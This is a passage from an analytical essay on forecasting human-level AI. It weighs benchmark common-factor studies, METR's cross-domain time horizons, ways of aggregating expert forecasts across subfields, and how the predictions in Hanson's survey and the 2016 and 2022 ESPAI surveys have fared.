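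Epoch AI justifies a single index partly by how well benchmarks agree. For each pair of benchmarks, Epoch AI compared the rankings of the models that had taken both. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Its description of the method has those two figures the other way round, probably by mistake.)

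Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the single dimension leaves unexplained. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the nearest matches in the data. The first component accounted for only about half of the variation. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but it could be interpreted. Models ranked high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, which involve carrying out a series of actions, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's model Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

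The first component's share depends on which tests and models are included, just as the earlier averages depended on the list of subfields. Ruan and colleagues' eight tests were all text, while Epoch AI's included video and controlling a computer. Epoch AI also had to fill in many missing scores, so the difference between 80% and half may not come entirely from the variety of tests.

### What the calendar explains

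In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined how much of the common factor comes from newer models being better at everything. Zhu used data from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, including 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79.

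It would be a mistake to look up 0.79 in the table for the ten subfields, which would put the first arrival at about 17 years and the last at about 53. If two abilities improve steadily for unrelated reasons, newer models will beat older ones at both. The scores will then correlate strongly across models of different ages, even though nothing that delays one ability would delay the other. Epoch AI similarly warns about its own figures that benchmarks whose results span many years will tend to agree, because almost any test ranks a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

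Zhu therefore removed the part of each score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the variance shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per setting, the drop was 24 points. Zhu also cites an earlier study by Ryan Kearns, who removed the effect of model size instead of date and found that the average correlation between test items fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

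Much of the common factor remains after these corrections. Correcting for date may even remove too much, because it also removes the newer models' real improvements. But the remaining correlation is between models, and a forecaster needs the correlation between surprises, such as how much later to expect translation if vision takes ten years longer than expected. The benchmark studies make a positive correlation between surprises more plausible but don't measure its size.

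Zhu ran a second test that is a little closer to how a forecaster would use the scores. It held back each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, though the plain average did better with some prediction methods. A single number can therefore predict most of the variation, at least for the kinds of tests already on leaderboards.

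Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve that ability improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

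Arrival dates would still be linked in a contingent world, because the same companies pay for progress in every ability and a collapse in investment would delay them all. But the link would be weaker for abilities that few customers want. Epoch AI suggests testing its two explanations by checking whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual follow the general factor. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, though, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

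### Uneven progress across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares how fast AI is progressing on different kinds of task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by its time horizon, which is the time a human professional would need for tasks the model can complete half of the time. Its original tests covered only software and research, so for the comparison it used nine existing benchmarks that had some estimate of human working times and published scores for many models. It analysed Tesla self-driving data with a separate method.

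| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |

For computer use, a 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings. At one doubling every four months, closing it takes just under two years, which matches METR's estimate of the lag. At one doubling every 20 months, the rate for self-driving, closing the same gap would take more than nine years. If both trends continued for five years, horizons that double every four months would grow about 33,000-fold, while the self-driving figure would grow eightfold.

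Epoch AI gives another example of this unevenness, from computer use. People succeeded about 73% of the time on a set of simple tasks that took them a median of about 112 seconds, while the best systems then available succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

METR treats any single benchmark's result as noisy. Many of the human completion times are estimates, and some leaderboards lack the best models. Benchmark creators may favour domains where they expect progress soon, which would make progress look faster and more uniform than it is. Self-driving is the only physical task in the comparison. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly don't test. METR had so few domains with short horizons that it couldn't tell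 whether they would catch up or stagnate.

The comparison is over a year old, and the levels have surely changed since. In 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still described AI's abilities as "jagged" relative to people's. METR expected time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

None of this contradicts a common factor. A domain that starts further back or improves more slowly should have its own, later forecast, and an analyst can include that without changing ρ. Self-driving could improve more slowly than software every year and still speed up whenever software does. METR found no domain with clearly slower than exponential growth, but we would see steady growth everywhere with or without shared surprises.

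### Rising together without arriving together

Perfectly correlated subfields can still reach human level at different times. In the earlier example with nine scores at 90 and one at 10, the scores rose in perfect step, yet the tenth subfield reached human level 40 years after the others. The dates for perfectly correlated subfields in the correlation table coincide only because all ten have the same median. When the tenth subfield had a median of 300 years and the others 30, the last subfield reached human level after about 305 years under independence, and perfect correlation would shorten that only to 300.

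Studies of the common factor discard this information at the start. Zhu rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread across models before looking for factors. A benchmark on which the best model nearly matches people then looks the same as one on which it does very poorly, if both rank the models alike.

The ECI doesn't measure the distance to human level either. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, notes that the index supports relative comparisons between models, not claims about absolute capability. It also quotes Epoch AI's caution that narrow models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". A specialist system could therefore bring its subfield to human level without scoring high on the index.

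The least advanced subfields are the least likely to appear in the data. A test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with anything, and tests that few models have taken tend to be left out of the analysis. Zhu excluded the leaderboard's only benchmark with images because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to 66 at most. The evidence for a common factor comes overwhelmingly from tasks done on a screen. For an AI that must also do physical work, the last date may depend on subfields that these studies never included.

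### Asking experts about dependence

Researchers could ask experts for conditional forecasts. Suppose an expert gives vision and grasping a 50% chance each of reaching human level by 2045, but would give grasping 67% if they knew vision would reach that level by then. The chance of both is then 33% instead of the 25% under independence, and the chance of at least one is 67% instead of 75%. In the one-factor model, this answer corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The expert should also give grasping 33% if vision does not reach human level by 2045, because the two conditional chances have to average 50%. Asking for both can therefore help researchers identify experts who misunderstood the question.

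Ten subfields form 45 pairs, which is a lot to ask a busy researcher about. Even complete answers about pairs would not determine the chance that all ten subfields advance together. For example, suppose vision and grasping are independent with a 50% chance each, and translation arrives only if exactly one of them does. Every pair is then independent, but the chance that all three arrive is zero, not the 12.5% it would be if all three were independent together.

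A shorter questionnaire could ask about shared causes instead. Each specialist would forecast their own subfield twice, once assuming that investment in AI keeps growing and once assuming that it collapses. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and each of ten subfields has an 80% chance of arriving by 2045 in the first and 20% in the second. Each subfield then has a 50% chance overall. If the subfields are otherwise independent, the chance that all ten arrive is about 5%, compared with 0.1% for ten fully independent subfields. Specialists would forecast only the subfield they know, so the survey would still draw on the detailed knowledge that Hanson wanted from his respondents. ESPAI has asked how much slower AI progress would have been with less computing power or funding, but that question covers past progress in AI as a whole, not future progress in each subfield.

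Existing answers can't replace questions about whether success at one task makes success at another more likely. In the 2023 ESPAI, each respondent forecast four tasks, so an analyst could check whether people who gave early dates for one task also gave early dates for the others. This would identify optimists, but it wouldn't show whether any of them thinks the tasks are linked in this way.

Pooling forecasts one subfield at a time can understate the chance that all the subfields advance. Suppose one expert gives each of five subfields a 90% chance by 2050, another gives each 10%, and both consider the subfields independent. Their chances for all five are 59% and 0.001%, which average about 30%. If the analyst pools each subfield first, every subfield gets 50%, and multiplying the five gives 3%. The lower figure ignores a link between the subfields, because evidence that the optimist is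 right about one is also a reason to trust the optimist about the others. When the same people forecast every subfield, it is better to combine the subfields within each person's forecast and then pool across people. This isn't possible with specialists who each cover one subfield, so their forecasts need a separate estimate of how the subfields depend on each other.

### Maps of prerequisites

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to record how some capabilities depend on others. Experts list milestones on the way to an event such as human-level AI, then draw arrows between them. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B, and sometimes that B is impossible without A. The experts then look for milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks for important later ones. The paper calls these milestones canaries, after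 the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on interviews in which 25 experts, including computer scientists, cognitive scientists and neuroscientists, described the main limitations of current machine learning. They turned these limitations into milestones and drew the arrows between them themselves, so the map is their hypothesis, not the experts' joint view. They suggested three canaries, or early warning signs: representations that separate the elements of an input so that a system can recombine them, flexible memory, and reasoning about things the system can't observe, such as intentions.

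The last-needed rule is simpler when arrows mark strict prerequisites. On their map, abstract concepts may be a prerequisite for reasoning about unobservable things, which in turn matters for reasoning about causes. If each step is strictly necessary, an AI that can reason about causes already has the other two abilities. If the chances of reaching the three abilities by some date are 90%, 80% and 70%, in that order, the chance of having all three is 70%, the highest the Fréchet bounds allow. Treating them as independent would give about 50%.

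A prerequisite shared by several subfields also produces a common factor. Suppose five subfields must all wait for flexible memory, and each then needs further time of its own. If the wait for memory and the further waits are independent and equally uncertain, any two of the five arrival dates have a correlation of 0.5. The arrival of flexible memory would then be a reason to revise all five forecasts.

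The map doesn't show how long an ability takes to follow its prerequisite, however, and these times may differ a lot. It shows recombinable representations as a prerequisite for both mathematical reasoning and flexible memory. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, so if the map is right, the same prerequisite can lead to one ability years before the other. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that later maps could include timescales. Experts could supply these as conditional forecasts, estimating for each arrow from A to B how many years after A B would arrive.

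## What became of the surveyed subfields

Hanson's first respondents answered in 2012, and fourteen years is long enough to check some of their estimates. At a constant rate, a subfield that covers 5% of the distance in twenty years should gain 3.5 percentage points in fourteen. The table extends each answer to 2026 at the rate it implies.

| Subfield | Predicted gain since the answer, in points | Predicted total by 2026 |
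| --- | --- | --- |
| Analogical reasoning | 3.5 | 8.5% |
| Knowledge representation | 7 | 17% |
| Computer-assisted training | Under 0.7 | Under 1.7% |
| Language (Cardie's answer) | 13 | 33% |
| Language (Kautz's answer) | 5 | 15% |
| Robotic grasping | Under 0.6 | Under 1.6% |
| Robotics | 2.5 | 7.5% |
| Understandable explanation | Under 0.3 | Under 0.8% |

Nobody can measure a gain of 3.5 points, so no evidence could confirm these predictions, but finding a subfield most of the way to human level would refute them.

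A forecast date for AI as a whole can be wrong because subfields advance faster or slower than their experts expected, or because the rule for combining the experts' forecasts is flawed. Comparing the subfields' progress with the forecasts tests only the forecasts. To test the rule, an analyst has to apply it to the subfields' actual state and see whether the result makes sense.

### Language, analogy and knowledge

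Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), reviewed the oldest answers about ten years after Hanson began collecting them. He concluded that the method gave very bad predictions almost everywhere he looked. He had already called the survey uninformative about five years before this review, so his criticism wasn't only hindsight. His judgements were quick and mostly based on his own impressions, but newer evidence bears on several of them.

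Christiano thought language had gained far more than another 20% in a decade, because it was becoming hard to write down a language task on which models did worse than people. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), models now outperform human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. These exams leave out most of what people use language for at work.

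*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks closer to ordinary work. It uses more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 they will complete most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time, at a quality the paper calls minimally sufficient. The sample includes only tasks that a language model could plausibly handle, so the results probably overstate AI's abilities.

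Language systems had not reached human level by late 2025, if that means doing nearly all paid text work acceptably. Still, a system with these results seems unlikely to be only 15% or 33% of the way there.

For analogical reasoning, Christiano gave an OpenAI language model ten problems of the kind Melanie Mitchell had used in her research, where the task is to change one string of letters by analogy with another. The model got nine right. He marked it wrong for answering "zb" to "if a becomes ab, what does z become?", because he presumed the intended answer was "zy". Ten puzzles from a published list are a small test, and the model may have seen some in training, but a model shouldn't do nearly this well on the standard problems of a subfield that has covered 8.5% of the distance.

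The ARC-AGI puzzles are harder to solve from memory. GPT-5 solved fewer than one in five of the ARC-AGI-2 set in 2025, but scores on ARC-AGI puzzles have since climbed steeply. The puzzles don't test the looser analogies people draw, such as between a new legal case and an old one, and the percentage solved doesn't measure how close a system is to human level.

Christiano skipped knowledge representation because he didn't know what progress in it would mean. Progress has been large if the aim was a machine that knows a great deal and can use it. GPT-5 scored 90 out of 100 for general knowledge on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. But a language model's success is little evidence of progress if the aim was to write knowledge down as explicit facts and rules that a program can reason with, because the model answers questions without using that method. Murray Shanahan's estimate of 10% could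 therefore have been fair for that method but very poor for the aim of building a knowledgeable machine.

Computer-assisted training has no agreed measure of progress either. Christiano guessed that any reasonable measure would show much more than 5% progress in ten years, while Wendy Hall's figure was under 1% in twenty. A system's exam scores don't settle this, because it can know a subject well and teach it badly. A proper comparison would measure how much students learn from a machine and from a good human tutor.

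Judgments of progress in Thore Husfeldt's subfield, understandable explanation, depend even more on the standard used. One of the 32 narrow tasks, or milestones, in the 2016 ESPAI was to explain a machine's moves in any computer game it plays well. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, this required only an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman". In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander judged that AI had met this milestone in 2022. But an explanation can feel complete and be false. A language model can write a fluent account of a chess program's move without any information about the calculation that produced it. If Husfeldt meant true explanations of how a system reached its decision, fluent prose is weak evidence against his 0.5%.

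### Hands, robots and eyes

Hanson's low figures look easiest to defend for physical work. Christiano found progress in grasping hard to evaluate, but he doubted anyone could argue for less than 10% in the previous ten years. He thought AI might be roughly at human level at grasping in simulation. Simulation is easier because a simulated hand doesn't have to deal with worn parts or with a sock that crumples differently each time.

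Alexander judged that, by 2023, AI had not folded laundry as well as people or assembled arbitrary Lego sets. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the same survey and found that robotics had advanced more slowly than respondents expected. The OECD's ratings from November 2024 placed physical interaction among AI's weaker abilities, and in a 2025 comparison METR found much slower improvement in self-driving than in software.

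None of this evidence directly measures progress in grasping, Aaron Dollar's subfield. A laundry test also depends on vision and planning, and driving involves no grasping. The evidence is also one to three years old. It is enough to show that robotics lagged behind language, but not to determine whether grasping has covered 1.6% of the distance or 30%.

Early vision may not belong in the check. Christiano thought AI was close to or past human level at it, but he also noted that Timothy Meese, who studies early vision in humans, might have been estimating how much scientists understand of it. If so, his 5% could still be right, because machines can recognise faces without scientists understanding how the human brain does it, but the estimate would not belong in a forecast of AI.

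### What can be said for Hanson

Hanson never defined human level, a problem that affects more than Meese's answer. An expert could have meant matching an average person on a standard test or matching the best people at everything the subfield covers. Several subfields in the table have come a long way by the lower standard but much less far by the higher one. The rule that experts should judge each field as people conceived it twenty years earlier also helps Hanson, since a neural network's success at answering questions isn't obviously progress in knowledge representation as researchers saw it in 1992.

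Hanson also made his forecast conditional. His original post said that AI probably had at least a century to go, and perhaps a great many centuries, "at current rates of progress". If those rates changed after 2012, the condition failed, but the calculation was sound.

These replies are a better defense of the respondents than of the forecast. If nobody knows what 5% of the way to human level means, dividing twenty years by it doesn't give a meaningful date. And a forecast of several centuries is useful only if the rates hold for much longer than a few years. In any case, the replies don't justify the figures for language, because exams and paid text work were already part of what researchers hoped language systems would handle, and the gains there are far larger than 5 or 13 points. Christiano is right about language, but his case is much weaker for grasping and explanation.

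He also suggested that experts would give much higher percentages if asked the same question again. Repeating the survey would be cheap, and researchers could ask each expert to state what human level means in their subfield, so that the new answers could be checked in a way the old ones can't.

### The milestones of 2016

The 32 milestones are easier to grade, because the survey team described each one and respondents gave dates for it. Levermore counted ten that AI had publicly met by February 2023, when respondents had expected about nine. Many descriptions leave room for judgement, so his 90% interval for the number met was 7 to 15.

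He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The survey's median forecasts scored 0.19. Making every forecast 1.5 times later or earlier would have worsened the score to about 0.26 or 0.27. After publishing, he changed his judgement on two milestones, Starcraft and the explanation of game moves. This raised the experts' score to 0.21 and cut their advantage over a constant 50% forecast by a third.

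Alexander's verdict was similar. He found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and so saw no bias in either direction. This balance depends on how one scores the list:

| Way of scoring the milestones in 2023 | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander's tally | 6 | 6 |
| Also counting those met up to a year after their date as late | 6 | 9 |
| Treating two of the early ones as still unmet | 4 | 6 |
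| Using the survey paper's pooled dates | At least 9 | 4 |

The third row comes from an inconsistency in Alexander's article. In his first table, AI could build a 3D scene from video by 2021 and transcribe accented speech by 2022, but his later tables list both as not yet achieved.

The last row uses the same outcomes as Alexander's tally but different forecast dates. Alexander used the median year that respondents gave for a 50% chance. The survey paper's pooled dates also include respondents who were asked for probabilities, who often gave later forecasts. For example, the median respondent asked for a year gave a 50% chance of a computer-written top-40 song in ten years, but the median respondent asked for the chance within ten years gave only 27.5%. The pooled dates are therefore later for many milestones, so AI reached more milestones ahead of forecast. High-school history essays were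 forecast for 2023 on Alexander's dates and around the start of 2026 on the pooled ones.

The number of milestones due by now also depends on which dates are used. On Alexander's dates, 28 of the 32 fall due by the end of 2026. On the pooled dates, 20 fell due within ten years, by mid-2026, and one more (explaining game moves) later that summer. The pooled date for beating the best Go players after playing only as many games as a human does is about nine years later than Alexander's.

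In Alexander's first table, AI had met 11 of the 28 milestones by 2023. Six others were already late because their forecast dates had passed. The remaining 11 had forecast dates from 2024 to 2026: three in games, two in robotics, three in speech and music, and one each in translation, image recognition and physics. The total number of late milestones is therefore between six, if AI met all 11 on time, and 17, if it met none of them on time. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than forecast in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics, so some of the five games and robotics tasks are the most likely to be late.

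The survey asked what labs could do, whether or not they had done it, so public results may understate progress in games. A lab that could beat the best Angry Birds players may have no reason to try.

One milestone outside the 28 is strong evidence for the opposite. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition around 2050. The AI Index results for competition mathematics make it look likely that AI will do so more than twenty years early. They don't prove that it already has, since a human baseline may be lower than the level of the best Putnam entrants.

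### What happened when the survey team asked again

The 2022 survey repeated the milestones with the same wording, and its respondents did much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that were reached earlier than forecast and none that were reached later. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% intervals. Some had already been reached before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the respondents forecast the poker milestone for 2027. The judges ruled that ChatGPT met five others about three months after the survey closed, while the respondents had forecast that those would take four to ten years.

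Between the two surveys, forecast dates moved later by a mean of about one year and a median of three years. The difference comes from three milestones whose forecasts moved earlier: proving new theorems by 29 years, the Putnam by 24 and writing a bestseller by 14. Without them, the mean change would also be a little over three years. Using the median treats these three as outliers, but for the Putnam, at least, the outlier was the most valuable information in the list, because it moved the forecast from 2051 to 2027.

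The order in which milestones arrived also matters for aggregation, because the first-success and last-needed rules each rely on a single subfield. The forecast order in the 2016 survey was somewhat informative, since the Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.31 when Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones. In 2022, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon people expected AI to master tasks and how soon it did.

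The pooled 2016 forecasts show that a forecast of the first success can have the right date but the wrong milestone. The earliest of the 32 forecasts was for Angry Birds, in three years, or mid-2019. AI met its first milestone in 2019, but it was poker. Angry Birds was still unmet when Alexander wrote in 2023.

### Superhuman and still not AI

Constraint satisfaction is a cleaner test of the first-success rule because it involves no forecast. Machines had reached human level in this subfield by the mid-1990s, but nobody considered that human-level AI. A program that produces a perfect timetable can't explain it to the teachers or notice that one of them is ill.

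Better information about the other subfields would not change this result, because the rule fails for task categories even when its inputs are correct. Hanson's notes contain a second example. Peter Norvig told him in 2014 that search engines had far surpassed people at finding all the pages relevant to a query. Pluribus is a third example, since winning at poker did not bring it any closer to translating a letter.

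The counterexample doesn't count against the rule for rival approaches, which requires success in building AI as a whole. But someone who classifies constraint satisfaction as an approach could mistake its success at timetabling for that broader success.

### Has the median subfield arrived?

Hanson's list has eleven subfields once the answers within language and within constraints are pooled, so the median is reached when a sixth subfield qualifies. A generous grader could count five: constraint satisfaction, language, analogical reasoning, knowledge representation and early vision. The sixth would have to come from probability methods, big data analysis or computer-assisted training. A strict grader, who wants reliable performance across a whole subfield, might count only constraint satisfaction.

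For the seven subfields that look most like task categories, the median date is when the fourth reaches human level. A generous grader would say that language, analogical reasoning and early vision already have. Computer-assisted training is probably the closest of the other four, so the median rule could make the date of human-level AI depend on whether machines teach as well as people do, which hardly anyone would choose as the deciding question.

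Opinion is far from settled on whether AI has reached human level, so it is too early to say that the rule has passed its first real test. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five, and 3.9% thought it could never be built. The month before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might open the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article on the Greek site Insider.gr.

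A small poll of 103 people defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. This definition excludes grasping and robotics, which leaves nine of Hanson's subfields. The median is the fifth, and the generous grader has exactly five. Two people can therefore agree about every subfield and still disagree about AGI because only one of them includes robots.

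They can also disagree about how many subfields are enough. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A 90% threshold is far above the median, though his applies to jobs rather than subfields. In the earlier example of ten independent subfields, the ninth arrived after 66 years, while the median subfield's date was 30 years.

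Alexander considers AI already smart enough in some sense for most of this work. He thinks it lacks the ability to act on its own initiative, understand its situation and avoid making things up, and that poor long-term learning could also hold it back. None of these is on Hanson's list. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so many researchers also seem to think that something important is still missing. It may be something that no subfield of 2012 covered, in which case a median of the surveyed subfields can't account for it.

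The median does better if the 22.3% are right, because the generous grader's median and the arrival of AGI would then fall within a few years of each other. But this would be weak support for the rule, because the subfields that depend on text have moved together. Mertens and colleagues found steady gains across many text-based tasks, which they describe as a rising tide, and little sign of abrupt jumps confined to a few. If several subfields arrive at nearly the same time, the outcome doesn't show which of them mattered. The rules still give clearly different results in robotics, which has lagged.

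### Wrong inputs and wrong rules

On the generous count, half of the subfields took about fourteen years from the first answer, while the forecast was 380 years. The error came from the respondents' answers. Five of them gave the same 5%, so no rule could have avoided the error by choosing a different subfield from the middle of the list.

Forecasters with much better data have erred in the same direction, though by much less. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts covering the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

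Superforecasters may have adjusted their forecasts since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, superforecasters' median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The median has a better record when it pools forecasts of one quantity. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* took the median of its participants' forecasts for 2025 and found it about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI. These results are not evidence that AI will arrive when the middle subfield does.

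Correcting the inputs affects AI Impacts and Hanson differently, because only AI Impacts treated the arrival of the median subfield as the arrival of AI. If the generous grader's five subfields and one more have arrived, AI Impacts' date moves from 2392 to 2026 or earlier, which most researchers in the Cybernews poll would reject. For Hanson, the correction removes the two to four centuries, but his lower bound holds, because AI may still depend on robots, reliable explanations, or an ability that nobody listed.
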